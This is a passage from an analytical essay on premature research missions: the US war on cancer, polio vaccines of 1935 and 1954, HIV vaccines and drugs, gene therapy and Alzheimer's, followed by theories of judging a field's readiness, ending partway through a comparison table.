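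His defence of the research is more persuasive. He wrote in 1991 that the NCI had about a quarter of the NIH's budget in the 1980s but paid for half of the molecular biology research in the United States. He was a former director describing his own institute, but Rhoads remembered the spending similarly. Rhoads wrote that most of the money went to research on how cells grow and become cancerous, rather than to the endless hit-or-miss drug trials many people had feared. By then the NCI was using money that Congress had voted for a cure to build the knowledge that Marston had complained was missing in 1970.

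DeVita also wrote that 1976 had been too optimistic a date and that "everyone knew that". If they did, hardly any of them had told the public. The historians Grazia De Michele and Caitjan Gainty, writing in Undark, judge the war by the promise of a cure and conclude that it was lost. They argue that research on molecules and cells could not solve the problem, and that the country neglected environmental and lifestyle causes. They quote James Watson's description of the new funding in 1975 as "piles of soft money".

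De Michele and Gainty's criticism of the promise is fair, and the effect of smoking on the death rate supports their case for prevention. But they are too dismissive of research on cells, which produced imatinib, daraxonrasib and several other drugs that have lengthened the lives of people with advanced cancer. In breast cancer, their main example of activism for prevention, treatment has prevented far more deaths than screening, while the number of new cases per 100,000 women has risen.

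Nobody can know what would have happened if the government had spent the same money on questions that scientists chose for themselves. Other countries are a poor comparison because their doctors use American discoveries and drugs. The NCI's annual budget has grown 25-fold since 1971, according to The ASCO Post's *Research Letter Examines Changes in Cancer Mortality*, or about fourfold after inflation. The extra money might have produced much of the new biology under almost any system.

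The difference between funding cancer research with and without a mission was also fairly small, because the NCI was already spending much of its money on basic research and on grants. Without a mission, the main change would have been to its spending on planned work, such as the virus programme, the cancer centres and large clinical trials. Of these, the virus programme's cost is the hardest to justify. The trials are easier to defend, because a single scientist with an ordinary grant could not have organised hundreds of hospitals to compare treatments.

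Cancer research might well also have received less money without the promise of a cure. The NCI's budget had been shrinking after inflation before Lasker's campaign, and no comparable public movement supported James Shannon's call for more basic research. The realistic alternative may have been a smaller budget with more freedom. That makes the promise harder to condemn as a way of raising money, even though it was exaggerated.

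## How did other missions fare that began before the science was ready?

Cancer is a single case, and it could mislead us if other early missions went differently. We compare it with four other medical efforts: vaccines against polio, vaccines and drugs against HIV, gene therapy, and treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In each, researchers started without some essential piece of knowledge, and their early attempts disappointed. They had an effective polio vaccine twenty years after the first attempt failed, but they still have none for HIV after more than forty years of trying.

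### The polio vaccines of 1935

Polio is a viral infection that mostly strikes children and paralyses a small share of those who catch it. President Franklin Roosevelt, whom the disease had paralysed in 1921, was a patron of the American campaign against it. From 1934, people across the country held dances on his birthday to raise money, and a Birthday Ball Commission began to spend part of the proceeds on research. The aim was to "wipe out the disease itself", according to *Polio* (Emrich and Richter, 2021).

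Most of the research money went towards making a polio vaccine, and little towards understanding the virus. The virologist Thomas Rivers, who later advised the commission, confirmed this in an oral history (Benison 1967, *Tom Rivers*). Simon Flexner, who led polio research at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, did not think anyone could make a practical vaccine then.

Maurice Brodie and William Park, also in New York, tried anyway. They treated spinal cord from infected monkeys with formaldehyde to inactivate the virus. Too much formaldehyde weakened the vaccine, so they treated the tissue just long enough to stop it infecting monkeys. In *Active Immunization Against Poliomyelitis* (1935), they reported three general reactions in more than 2,300 vaccinations and called the vaccine "perfectly safe". All ten children they had tested after two doses had antibodies, the proteins in the blood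 that recognise a virus.

John Kolmer in Philadelphia used live virus. He had passed it through a long series of monkeys and treated it with the chemical sodium ricinoleate, and believed it could no longer infect people. *A Successful Method for Vaccination Against Acute Anterior Poliomyelitis* (Kolmer, Klugh and Rule, 1935) reported that the vaccine had protected all eighteen monkeys in a series. Brodie objected that nobody could know whether the virus had become harmless to humans until thousands of people had received it.

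Thousands of people received Kolmer's vaccine, and the virus in it was not harmless. The blog Vaccines on Trial (2014) quotes Kolmer's later admission that nine cases of polio had occurred among 10,725 people given his vaccine in 1935, or about 84 per 100,000. In *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, an essay on the later Salk vaccine, the statistician Paul Meier takes 50 per 100,000 as a typical yearly rate in the 1950s, when polio was more common. Kolmer's vaccine may therefore have carried a higher risk of polio than a whole season of ordinary exposure.

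James Leake of the US Public Health Service collected twelve cases of paralysis, six of them fatal, after vaccination with Kolmer's or Brodie's vaccine. Vaccines on Trial's *048* (2014) explains why the series was convincing even though any one child might have caught polio elsewhere: the children fell ill one or two weeks after an injection, lived away from any epidemic, and tended to be paralysed first in the part of the body that had been injected. Most of the suspicion fell on Kolmer's vaccine, and the evidence against Brodie's was much weaker. At a meeting in St Louis in November 1935, Leake accused Kolmer of murder. Both vaccines were abandoned after the meeting. Rivers recalled that Brodie soon lost his university post and that Kolmer and Park retired.

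No one knew whether Brodie's vaccine protected anyone. *Results of Field Studies with the Brodie Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (Gilliam and Onstott, 1936) describes how the Public Health Service tried to find out in four towns in North Carolina and Virginia. Parents signed up 1,452 children, and the investigators chose about half to receive the vaccine and kept the rest as a comparison group. Only 458 children came for their injections, and half of those had a painful or lasting reaction at the site. At Meier's rate of 50 cases per 100,000, one would expect about a quarter of a case a year among 458 unvaccinated children. Without a severe local outbreak, the trial could not have distinguished a perfect vaccine from a useless one. Gilliam and Onstott knew this when they began, and they knew of no earlier polio vaccine study with strict controls.

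### What researchers learned before the next vaccine

Brodie and Park thought that polio was "exclusively" an infection of the brain and spinal cord and that the virus reached them along the nerves. According to *Polio Preventive*, a Time article from the period, the discovery that the virus went up the nerve of smell had sped up the search for a vaccine. The same idea led doctors in Alabama and Toronto to spray children's noses with chemicals. The sprays were not shown to prevent polio, and some people permanently lost their sense of smell.

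The mistake came partly from the choice of monkey. Flexner worked with rhesus monkeys, which catch polio through the nose but not from infected food. Constantin Levaditi in Paris had infected a different species by feeding it the virus, but Flexner disputed the result, and his reputation led others to accept his view. In 1936 Albert Sabin and Peter Olitsky grew the virus in human nerve tissue but in no other tissue. Their strain had already spent twenty years passing from one monkey's brain to another, so it was a poor model of the virus that infects children. Five years later Sabin himself found that the virus enters through the digestive tract, after he and his assistants travelled to morgues in three states to examine people who had died in an epidemic.

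By 1952 researchers had also found the virus in the blood before paralysis began. *Diagnostic Methods Used in Detecting Poliomyelitis in Paleopathological Research* gives the modern account, in which the virus moves from the mouth and gut to the bloodstream and then, in a small proportion of cases, to the nerves. This route explained how an injected vaccine could work, because antibodies in the blood could stop the virus before it reached the nerves. Brodie and Park had no such explanation for their vaccine. They argued that antibodies from recovered patients could not treat polio because the antibodies would never reach the nerve cells, yet they measured their own vaccine by the antibodies it raised in the blood.

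There were also three types of poliovirus, and a vaccine made from one would not reliably protect a child against the other two. Rivers thought researchers had been slow to look for types because Flexner and another eminent colleague behaved as if only one existed. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which replaced the Birthday Ball Commission in 1938, paid for a programme to sort the known strains by type. Jonas Salk, a young virologist in Pittsburgh, took part and later said most people saw the job as "routine drudgery".

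The discovery that made large-scale production of polio vaccine possible came from a laboratory working on other diseases. In Boston, John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins were trying to grow viruses outside the body. In the late 1940s Weller had flasks of human embryonic tissue left over from a chickenpox experiment, and Enders suggested adding poliovirus from the freezer. The virus grew, although the tissue contained no nerves. The three then grew all the types of poliovirus, and vaccine makers no longer had to harvest it from the nerves of infected monkeys.

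Free research deserves only part of the credit for this. The foundation had helped pay for Enders's laboratory with a five-year grant for basic work on viruses. It planned the typing programme, whose task it could specify, and let Enders choose his own questions. It used donations from the public to support both planned and undirected research on one disease, the two approaches that Lasker's allies and the NIH's leaders later argued about.

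### The Salk trial

Salk used formaldehyde, as Brodie had, but he began with all three types of virus, grown in monkey kidney cells. After promising small trials in 1952 and 1953, the foundation paid for a national test in 1954.

The trial had to be large because polio was rare. In Meier's example, a vaccine prevents half of all cases, and polio strikes 50 in every 100,000 unvaccinated children. With 40,000 children in each group, the trial would find about 20 cases among the unvaccinated and 10 among the vaccinated. Chance alone commonly produces a gap of five or six cases, so the result would be suggestive at best. With 100,000 in each group, the numbers would be about 50 and 25, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. The planners wanted a wide margin because polio rates vary so much from place to place and only about half of cases involve paralysis.

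Some health departments refused to join unless the trial used a placebo, so in about half the areas investigators randomly assigned children to vaccine or placebo. Neither the families nor the diagnosing doctors knew which one a child had received. Elsewhere, investigators vaccinated second graders and compared them with first and third graders. Meldrum's *A calculated risk* reports that 623,972 children received vaccine or placebo and more than a million others served as observed controls. Time's *The big news came in three words* reported only 1,013 suspected polio cases among all the children studied, or about 55 per 100,000, close to the rate Meier's example assumes. The vaccine was 80 to 90 per cent effective against paralytic polio.

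The government licensed six manufacturers within hours of the announcement on 12 April 1955. Two weeks later, vaccinated children began to develop polio. One company, Cutter Laboratories, had released 120,000 doses that contained live virus because cell debris had shielded some of it from the formaldehyde. Emrich and Richter report that these doses paralysed 56 children, that 113 more people caught paralytic polio from them, and that ten people died. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* gives the same number of deaths but puts the number of people paralysed at 164.

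Salk's vaccine thus did more harm in its first weeks than both 1935 vaccines together, and from a fault that Brodie would have recognised. Yet manufacturers produced 400 million safe doses by 1962. The trial had shown enough benefit to justify fixing the vaccine, and investigators could find out what had gone wrong with one company's product. In 1935 nobody had evidence of a benefit to weigh against the deaths. *Epidemics to eradication* reports that paralytic cases in the United States peaked at more than 21,000 in 1952. They fell rapidly once the vaccines arrived.

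The two attempts are an imperfect test of the value of basic research, because Salk also had far more money and better trial methods, and one of Park's colleagues told Rivers that workers had made Brodie's vaccine in an "incredible sloppy manner". But even with careful manufacture, Brodie would not have known that he needed three types of virus, or had enough of each. Olitsky and a colleague tested the 1935 methods and found that a short treatment could leave a vaccine that gave monkeys polio, while a longer one killed the virus but left a vaccine that rarely protected them.

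According to *Harnessing Natural Mosaics*, Salk also went ahead with his polio vaccine while many questions were still open, even though the Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet, a future Nobel laureate, had suggested that a successful one might never come.

### HIV: a vaccine that failed and drugs that worked

Researchers established in 1984 that HIV causes AIDS. That year the US government forecast that a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. The forecast was only about testing, though people often remember it as a promise of a finished vaccine. It was not far off, since the first small trial in people began in 1987, according to *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*. The bigger mistake was thinking that a vaccine ready for testing would probably work. *Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development* concludes that researchers underestimated how hard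 it would be to develop a vaccine.

Researchers had good reasons for confidence. *A reflection on HIV/AIDS research after 25 years* reports that by 1985 they had a blood test and the virus's complete genetic sequence, and had identified most of its proteins and its main target cells. They knew far more about HIV than Salk had known about poliovirus. They also had a recent model in the hepatitis B vaccine licensed in 1986. Genetic engineers had put the gene for one of the hepatitis B virus's surface proteins into yeast, which then made the protein in quantity for the vaccine. HIV researchers tried to do the same with HIV's surface protein.

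The approach relied on natural infection leaving people reliably immune, which holds for hepatitis B and polio but not for HIV. People who recover from polio rarely catch it again, so vaccine makers knew that the body could defeat the virus and had only to provoke the same response safely. People infected with HIV do not clear it, and their immune response does not reliably prevent a second infection. *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* describes vaccine makers as seeking responses "that nature has not learned to produce". HIV also changes quickly, so one patient carries many variants. Because it inserts its genes permanently into the patient's cells, a vaccine has to stop it very early.

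The first large trial of an HIV vaccine, in the United States and Europe, ran from 1998 to 2003 and found no protection. Another, in Thailand, also failed. The vaccines raised antibodies that attached to the virus's outer protein, but these did not stop infection. Brodie had also judged his vaccine by antibodies, though he at least knew of recovered patients who had them and stayed well. There is still no licensed HIV vaccine.

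Drug developers working on the same virus in the same years succeeded. HIV needs certain enzymes to multiply. One is reverse transcriptase, which researchers already knew from tumour viruses. The drug AZT, which doctors began testing in 1985, interferes with it. Another is protease, which cuts the virus's long protein chains into working parts, and chemists designed drugs to block that too. Each drug soon failed when given alone because resistant viruses survived it. Doctors had met the same problem of resistance in childhood leukaemia, and by 1996 they were treating HIV the same way, with several drugs together. The combinations turned HIV from a usually fatal infection into one that most patients could live with, as long as they kept taking the pills.

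HIV drug developers could test in a laboratory dish whether a compound blocked a particular enzyme, then find out within weeks whether it worked in patients by measuring the virus in their blood. Some of their tools came from the cancer virus programme. Vaccine developers had to wait years to see who became infected, and they could not tell from early laboratory results which vaccine would protect people. Both groups drew on the same knowledge of HIV, so how much researchers knew in 1984 would not have predicted which group would succeed.

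### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting DNA into a patient's cells. Researchers usually deliver the DNA inside an altered virus, called a vector. Many inherited diseases come from a single faulty gene, so once biologists could identify and copy genes, supplying a working one seemed an obvious treatment. Doctors at the NIH gave the first patients modified cells in 1990. The field never had a single plan or a public deadline, but it had plenty of money, and people made many promises about it.

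In 1995 Harold Varmus, the NIH director and a co-discoverer of the origin of cancer genes, asked a panel to review gene therapy research. In its *Report and Recommendations* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995), the panel counted 106 approved human studies and 597 patients. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year, and industry was thought to be spending more. Nobody had definitively shown that any of the treatments worked.

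The main trouble was getting genes into enough of the right cells and keeping them active there. Every available vector had serious faults, and hardly anyone was studying why cells shut off the new genes. Gene therapy had not yet permanently corrected a genetic disease in a living animal, even in mice. Researchers also learned little from most of the human studies, which lacked controls and clear measures of success. When a treatment failed, they could not tell whether the gene had missed its target, been shut off, or worked without helping the patient.

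Orkin and Motulsky told the NIH to put more effort into vectors, stem cells and how each disease causes damage. They used cholesterol to illustrate the risk of the enthusiasm for genes. Researchers who worked out how the body regulates cholesterol had found an enzyme to block, which led to statins. The panel thought that if those researchers had been working in 1995, they might have gone straight to gene therapy and missed the drugs.

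The panel wanted fewer and better human experiments, each designed to answer a question, but it did not want to stop them. Its reasons are a good argument against waiting for basic science to finish. Mice with the faulty gene for cystic fibrosis do not develop the lung disease that harms human patients. Doctors had learned how strongly the body reacts to adenovirus, a common vector, only by treating patients.

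The review also opposed a large national supply of vectors, because nobody knew which kinds researchers would need. The cancer virus programme, by contrast, had stocked standard materials that many laboratories could use. The review accused firms of using early trials to attract investors, and company researchers complained about its tone, as Brown reported in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*.

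Four years later Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, joined a safety trial in Philadelphia, hoping to help others. He had a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, but according to *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust*, medication controlled it well and he led an active life. He died a few days after the infusion, the first person publicly identified as having died in a gene therapy trial. His immune system had reacted violently to the vector, an adenovirus. The panel had described that danger in 1995, but only in general terms, and doctors could not work out from its warning what dose would kill a particular patient.

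His death brought much closer scrutiny of the field. Researchers kept working, increasingly with other vectors, and the NIH relaxed its special oversight as the methods became familiar. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* describes how new guidelines in 2016 limited the agency's public review to a narrower set of studies. In 2017, 27 years after the first patients received gene therapy, the FDA approved a gene therapy for a rare form of inherited blindness. Treatments for other inherited diseases followed, including sickle cell disease in 2023. The original idea was sound, but researchers spent most of those 27 years finding a safe way to deliver the gene.

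### Alzheimer's disease

The closest recent parallel to the campaign for a cancer cure by 1976 is the US national plan on Alzheimer's disease, published in 2012. It set the goal of preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025. As with cancer, the planners chose a date although researchers had not agreed on its cause. Many suspected amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in patients' brains, but they disputed whether it drives the disease or is only one part of it.

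Two antibody drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed decline in large trials of people with early Alzheimer's. This is progress, and it supports the view that amyloid helps cause the disease. But the drugs slowed decline only a little, and they can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Whether so small a benefit counts as effective treatment is a matter of judgement, but the drugs did not prevent or stop the disease, so the plan missed its goal on any ordinary reading.

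### The cases that people remember

| Case | Aim | What researchers lacked | Result | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | A vaccine | Three virus types, the route through gut and blood, a way to grow the virus | 1935: at least 12 cases and 6 deaths, both vaccines withdrawn. 1954: 80–90% effective against paralysis | Virus typing, tissue culture, a very large trial |
| HIV | A vaccine ready to test by about 1986 | An example of natural immunity to copy | First trial in 1987, no licensed vaccine; effective drug combinations by 1996 | For drugs, known enzymes to block |
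| Gene therapy | Correcting faulty genes, no set date | Safe vectors, lasting gene activity | 597 patients by 1995 and no proven benefit; a death in 1999; approval for inherited blindness in 2017 | Better vectors |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention and effective treatment by 2025 | An agreed cause | Two drugs that modestly slow early disease | Drugs that remove amyloid |

On this evidence, cancer was fairly typical. The early attempts fell short of people's hopes, and where success came, it usually followed a specific discovery that the planners could not schedule. But four cases cannot show how often early missions fail, because they are not a random sample. They are famous because of a president, an epidemic or a death, and because the contrast between promise and result makes a good story.

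Early starts that went well tend to be left out of lists of premature missions. Nobody now calls Louis Pasteur premature, for example, though he knew less about viruses than Brodie did. *Antiviral Inactivated Vaccines* recounts that Pasteur made a rabies vaccine in 1885 from virus grown in rabbits' spinal cords. He did this more than sixty years before Enders's discovery, using much the same method that Brodie later tried with monkeys. Rabies is nearly always fatal once symptoms begin, so a bitten patient could accept a risk that would be intolerable in a vaccine for healthy children.

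Other failures are missing too. In 1965 doctors tested a formaldehyde-treated vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in young children. According to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*, about 65 per cent of the vaccinated children later caught the virus, and 80 per cent of those went to hospital. Salk's method had worked against polio ten years earlier, and the trial's doctors had more virology to draw on than he had. Someone who knew only the polio story might conclude that tissue culture and a proven method were enough to make a working vaccine.

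People also tend to judge whether the science was ready by how the mission turned out. Distillations, a history of science magazine, says public health experts thought Kolmer and Brodie had "jumped the gun". Flexner had doubted them beforehand, so this was not just hindsight. But Burnet doubted that a polio vaccine would ever succeed, and if Salk's trial had failed, historians would probably credit him with seeing that the science was not ready.

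## Can one tell in advance whether a field is ready for a mission?

Simon Flexner and Macfarlane Burnet both had doubts about a polio vaccine, and both knew the field as well as anyone, but only Flexner's doubts turned out to be right. A government that relied on eminent experts could therefore have been advised well or badly depending on whom it asked. From the 1960s onwards, several scholars looked for a more general way to judge whether a field is ready, meaning that more money and planning can be expected to reach a set practical goal.

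Four of the efforts described so far offer a check on their answers: the atomic bomb, Apollo, the treatment of childhood leukaemia and the virus programme.

### Ripeness and who judges it

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published "Criteria for Scientific Choice" in 1963. Federal spending on research and development had risen from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and he expected the government would soon have to choose between whole fields of science. The National Institutes of Health reprinted the essay in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, an anthology that a staff committee compiled for the agency's officials at about the time of the National Cancer Act.

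Weinberg proposed two internal criteria, which only specialists can apply: whether a field is ripe for exploitation, and whether its scientists are competent. His three external criteria were a field's value to technology, to neighbouring sciences and to society. He thought a field needed to do well on both the internal and external criteria to deserve large public support.

In a later essay in the same anthology, Weinberg explained that a field is ripe if the main thing holding it back is a lack of large-scale support. This test is clear, and it addresses the question Sidney Farber and Robert Marston disagreed about in 1970, which was whether cancer research lacked money and planning or fundamental knowledge.

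By this test, atomic bomb research was ready for a mission in late 1941. Physicists knew which quantities to measure and which materials to produce, and they needed accelerators and factories to do it. Childhood leukaemia research was ready around 1960, when doctors had several partly effective drugs and needed organised trials to find the best way to combine them.

Weinberg assessed the fields behind the other two missions at the time. In 1963 he called the ripeness of human spaceflight "somewhat unclear", because nobody knew how well people would tolerate radiation and weightlessness. Astronauts landed on the Moon six years later. His later essay ranked biomedical research first for public money and listed the role of viruses in animal leukaemia among its promising leads. He was right about biology as a whole, since work on those viruses led to the discovery of cancer genes. But a planner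 who applied the same reasoning to a human cancer vaccine would have approved the virus programme, because the reasoning didn't separate a field's ripeness for discoveries from its ripeness for the product its sponsors wanted.

Weinberg knew that people misjudged ripeness. He noted that the United States had begun a large effort to control nuclear fusion in 1952 because people thought success was much closer than it was. He then made a similar mistake about nuclear energy. He rated it as very ripe and thought that ten or fifteen years of work, at a tenth of the effort going into human spaceflight, would produce reactors that could tap an almost unlimited supply of fuel. More than sixty years later, these breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they burn, supply very little of the world's electricity. One reason is that ordinary uranium stayed cheap, which no test of scientific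 ripeness could have predicted.

Weinberg admitted that he was biased in favour of nuclear energy, and he saw the same problem in the expert panels that advised the government, where "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He wanted scientists from neighbouring fields to sit on these panels. That would have helped the virus programme, whose contractors reviewed one another's contracts. But outsiders can judge a field's importance more easily than its ripeness, which Weinberg thought only insiders could assess. His remedy therefore leaves that judgement to the people who have most to gain if the field is declared ripe.

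### Theories that put understanding first

In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, who worked at a research institute in Starnberg near Munich, proposed that readiness depends on the maturity of a science's theory. They called their idea finalization, from the Latin word for an end or purpose. It builds on Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers in an established field share a paradigm, a body of theory and model solutions that tells them which problems to work on. Mayntz and Schimank (1998), in *Linking Theory and Practice*, describe the three phases through which the Starnberg group thought a field passes:

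1. Researchers have no shared paradigm. Outside goals distract them from finding one.
2. They have a paradigm and are working out its consequences. Outside goals still do harm, because the science itself shows which problem to tackle next.
3. The central theory is settled, and several lines of further work are equally interesting to scientists. They now need outside goals to help them choose.

Apollo fits the third phase well. Newton's mechanics was complete for the purpose, and NASA's needs determined which orbits and engines people studied. The atomic bomb fits less clearly, because physicists had a good theory of how neutrons spread through metal but not of the force that holds a nucleus together. Weinberg noted in 1963 that high-energy physics had set out to explain that force and had been only modestly successful. A government that required a mature theory of the nucleus before starting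 on the bomb would still have been waiting that year.

The thesis gives the right answer for the atomic bomb only if the theory it requires to be mature is the one that governs the goal. The critical mass depended on neutron diffusion, so physicists did not need a full account of the nuclear force. This reading is sensible, but planners can apply it only if they know beforehand which theory matters.

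Cancer biology in 1964 was in the first phase, or at best early in the second, so the finalization thesis implies that aiming at a vaccine should have done harm. The three false discoveries of 1971 and the contracts that served Robert Huebner's own ideas support this prediction. The oncogene theory is evidence against it. Scheffler and Aviles trace that theory to the pursuit of a vaccine, and if they are right, an outside goal helped an immature science find a better theory.

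The Starnberg group itself studied attempts to direct theory towards the problem of cancer, on the border between biology and medicine. According to Mayntz and Schimank, studies of cancer, energy and environmental research supported the basic idea but complicated it so much that the three phases were no longer sharply distinct. Philosophical critics doubted that any theory is ever complete in the sense the group needed. Other sociologists found that outside influence affected the details of ordinary laboratory work. One biology group chose between mice and rats partly on the basis of the money available, and this choice changed both their results and their theoretical arguments. A young science therefore cannot be free of outside influence, though this does not mean that a deadline will help it.

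Childhood leukaemia is the main difficulty for the finalization thesis. Nobody had a mature theory of why blood cells become cancerous, yet research guided by a practical goal was very successful. A defender could reply that the thesis is about the growth of theory, and that doctors comparing drug combinations were not trying to build a theory. This reply saves the thesis, but it also means that a government could not use the thesis to decide whether to pay for the trials.

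Lewis Thomas, the physician who led the outside review of the NCI's cancer plan, held a similar view about medicine. In a 1971 essay, he divided medical technology into three kinds. The first is supportive care for diseases that doctors do not understand. The second, "halfway technology", deals with the damage a disease has done, as an organ transplant does, or keeps the patient alive despite the disease. The third, decisive kind, such as a vaccine or an antibiotic, comes from understanding how the disease works. He put most cancer treatment in the halfway class because surgery, radiation and drugs attack existing tumours but not their cause.

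Thomas (1986), in *Response to James H. Maxwell's Essay, "The Iron Lung"*, defended the idea with the example of polio. He respected the iron lung, which breathed for paralysed patients, and had seen a group of patients still alive on respirators ten years or more after they fell ill. But he called it a temporising device, aimed at the results of the disease. He also worried about cost. He estimated that American spending on medical care had risen from $10 billion in 1950 to about $350 billion in 1985, unadjusted for inflation, and blamed complex technology for a significant part of the increase.

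Thomas thought that once researchers had identified the types of poliovirus and grown them in tissue culture, a vaccine was "a sure thing". Cutter's faulty batches of vaccine showed that he was too confident.

Thomas's scheme works well for the virus programme, where it predicts no vaccine without more basic research, but badly for childhood leukaemia. Combined drugs were a halfway technology by his definition, yet most children with leukaemia now survive because of them. In 1986 Thomas still wrote that he was in "flat disagreement" with the idea that effective treatments would grow out of earlier ones without insight into the disease. He treated understanding as something doctors either have or lack, but the leukaemia doctors had only the part they needed, some knowledge of how their drugs worked.

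Thomas's scheme does not cover the bomb or Apollo, and he gave a reason for treating medicine separately. Engineers built steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat, and the engines helped physicists develop one. Thomas wrote that medicine had no such machine in its past. It had bleeding, mercury and a very short list of old remedies that worked, such as quinine and cowpox vaccination. The F-1 rocket engine supports his view of engineering, since it flew reliably long before anyone could fully explain how its fuel burned.

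### What kind of problem is it?

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not educate the children of its poor city districts or lift their families out of poverty. In his account, the Moon landing was a technical task with a clear goal that one agency could run and that threatened few people's interests. The city districts faced obstacles that more research money could not remove: people disagreed about the aims, many institutions would have had to change together, and nobody reliably knew what worked.

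Three of the four missions, the bomb, Apollo and leukaemia treatment, match Nelson's description of a Moon-like problem, and all three succeeded. People agreed on their aims, and specialists could do most of the work without changing how everyone else lived. But the virus programme also had an agreed aim and a single agency. It lacked the knowledge it needed, which a test based on agreement and organisation would not detect.

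Nelson's argument is more useful for explaining lung cancer. Doctors knew before the Act that smoking was the main cause, and the simplest remedy, quitting, required no new discovery. But people had to give up an addictive habit, legislators had to raise taxes and restrict smoking, and a profitable industry stood to lose money. Smoking therefore declined slowly, over decades, and nobody could have planned that decline the way they would plan a vaccine programme.

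In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a specialist in science policy, turned this line of thought into three rules for technological fixes, meaning technologies that solve a social problem without first requiring people to change. Weinberg had used the term earlier, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) reports that he saw the Manhattan Project as the model case, because a powerful weapon took the place of diplomacy. Sarewitz and Nelson wanted to help governments decide where such fixes are worth paying for and what to expect from them, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Their rules, in paraphrase, are:

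1. The technology itself must contain most of the link between cause and effect, so that it works in much the same way whoever uses it.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial measures.
3. Research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

*Three rules for technological fixes* contrasts vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Both have been studied extensively, but research has improved vaccination far more. The paper's rules explain this difference. A vaccine works inside the child's body, whichever nurse gives the injection. A reading method depends on the teacher, the class and the home, and educators disagree about how to measure success.

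Childhood leukaemia satisfies all three rules. Doctors everywhere could follow the same drug schedule and count survivors, and they already had drugs that worked for a time. Apollo satisfies them too, because engineers were improving rockets that already flew. The rules are therefore better than Thomas's scheme for recognising progress by trial and error.

The atomic bomb project fails the third rule. In late 1941 nobody had produced a chain reaction, let alone a weapon, so there was no technical core to improve. A government following the rules would have expected little from the project. The rules are most clearly wrong here, because they don't allow for a theory good enough to stand in for a working example.

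Whether the virus programme passes depends on what counts as the core. If the core is a human cancer vaccine, the programme fails, because none existed. But its planners could have argued that the polio vaccine was the kind of proven technology the rule requires, and HIV researchers could later have argued the same about the hepatitis B vaccine. An existing technique is good evidence only if the new problem resembles the old one in the ways that matter, and researchers may not know whether it does. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat the rules as a way to screen technologies within a longer process of choosing between them, which is safer than treating them as a final verdict.

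### Objections to testing for readiness

These tests are easier to apply once we know the result. Someone who knows that the bomb worked will see the theory of 1941 as solid and pay less attention to how widely estimates of critical mass varied. Weinberg accepted a related point about basic research. When physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody could have guessed that it would become a major tool for working out chemical structures. A fair test of readiness has to use only what people knew when they made the decision, and even then a historian chooses which of their opinions to quote.

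A mission can also create the science it lacks. Los Alamos measured the constants that its theorists needed, and the virus programme supplied the materials for much of the work on reverse transcriptase. Weinberg thought that governments could "force-feed" a field in this way. The Atomic Energy Commission had drawn many students into nuclear research by funding it heavily. Large budgets also made new experiments possible. The geneticist William Russell kept colonies of 100,000 mice at Oak Ridge to study radiation-induced mutations, which were too rare to measure in a small group.

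The later history of cancer research supports part of this objection. Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, found that the oncogene theory and new recombinant DNA methods spread together as a standard package that many different laboratories could adopt. Oncogene research then developed quickly. By the 1980s the mission's money had helped to create a readier field than the one it started with, but it had not produced the cure or the vaccine that its campaigners and planners had promised. The objection is therefore a good reason to fund a promising young field, though it gives little support for promising a particular product by a particular year.

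The moral objection to waiting is that more people die. Suppose a treatment would prevent 5 per cent of the 331,000 American cancer deaths of 1970. A mission that delivered it one year sooner would save about 16,500 people, or 1,650 on average if the mission had only a one in ten chance of success. Weinberg reasoned similarly when he compared medical research to war. He thought each victory mattered so much that society should accept a lower return on each dollar and stop adding money only when more would reduce total output.

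This argument is strong, but it applies to every way of saving lives. One has to compare the 1,650 with what the same money could achieve through basic research, better care or help for people who want to stop smoking. A premature mission can also kill people, as Kolmer's vaccine did, or make scientists reluctant to believe a real discovery, as happened with HTLV-1. Weinberg feared that a major failure in space would turn the public against science in general.

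### Five questions to ask beforehand

Each theory covers something that the others don't, so the five questions below combine ideas from all of them and from the case histories. None of the authors proposed these questions as a set.

1. Is there a governing theory that shows the goal is possible? This is the useful part of the finalization thesis. The theory need not cover the whole field, only the goal.
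2. Is there a technique that already works and can be improved? This comes from Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule. The technique has to work on the problem in hand, at least partly or for a time. Success on a similar problem doesn't count.
3. Can success be measured without dispute? Nelson's argument and the second rule both point to this. It covers intermediate results as well as the final one, since researchers need to know whether they are getting closer.
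4. Does the target stay still? None of the theories asks this directly. HIV shows why it matters, because the virus changes while researchers are trying to stop it.
5. Are experiments quick and cheap? Trial and error can replace a good deal of theory if each trial takes seconds or weeks, but not if it takes ten years.

The table lists the answers for the four missions at the time people had to decide, based as far as possible on what they knew then.

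| Question | Bomb, late 1941 | Apollo, May 1961 | Virus programme, 1964 | Childhood leukaemia, about 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing theory? | Yes: critical mass | Yes: mechanics and the rocket equation | No | No: cause unknown, drug action partly understood |
| Working technique? | No: no chain reaction yet | Yes: smaller rockets | No: vaccines worked only on other diseases | Yes: drugs that brought remissions |
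| Undisputed measure? | Yes | Yes | No: no agreed proof that a virus causes human cancer | Yes: cancer cells in blood and marrow, survival |
| Still target? | Yes | Yes | Unknown: one virus, several or none | Partly: cells become resistant |
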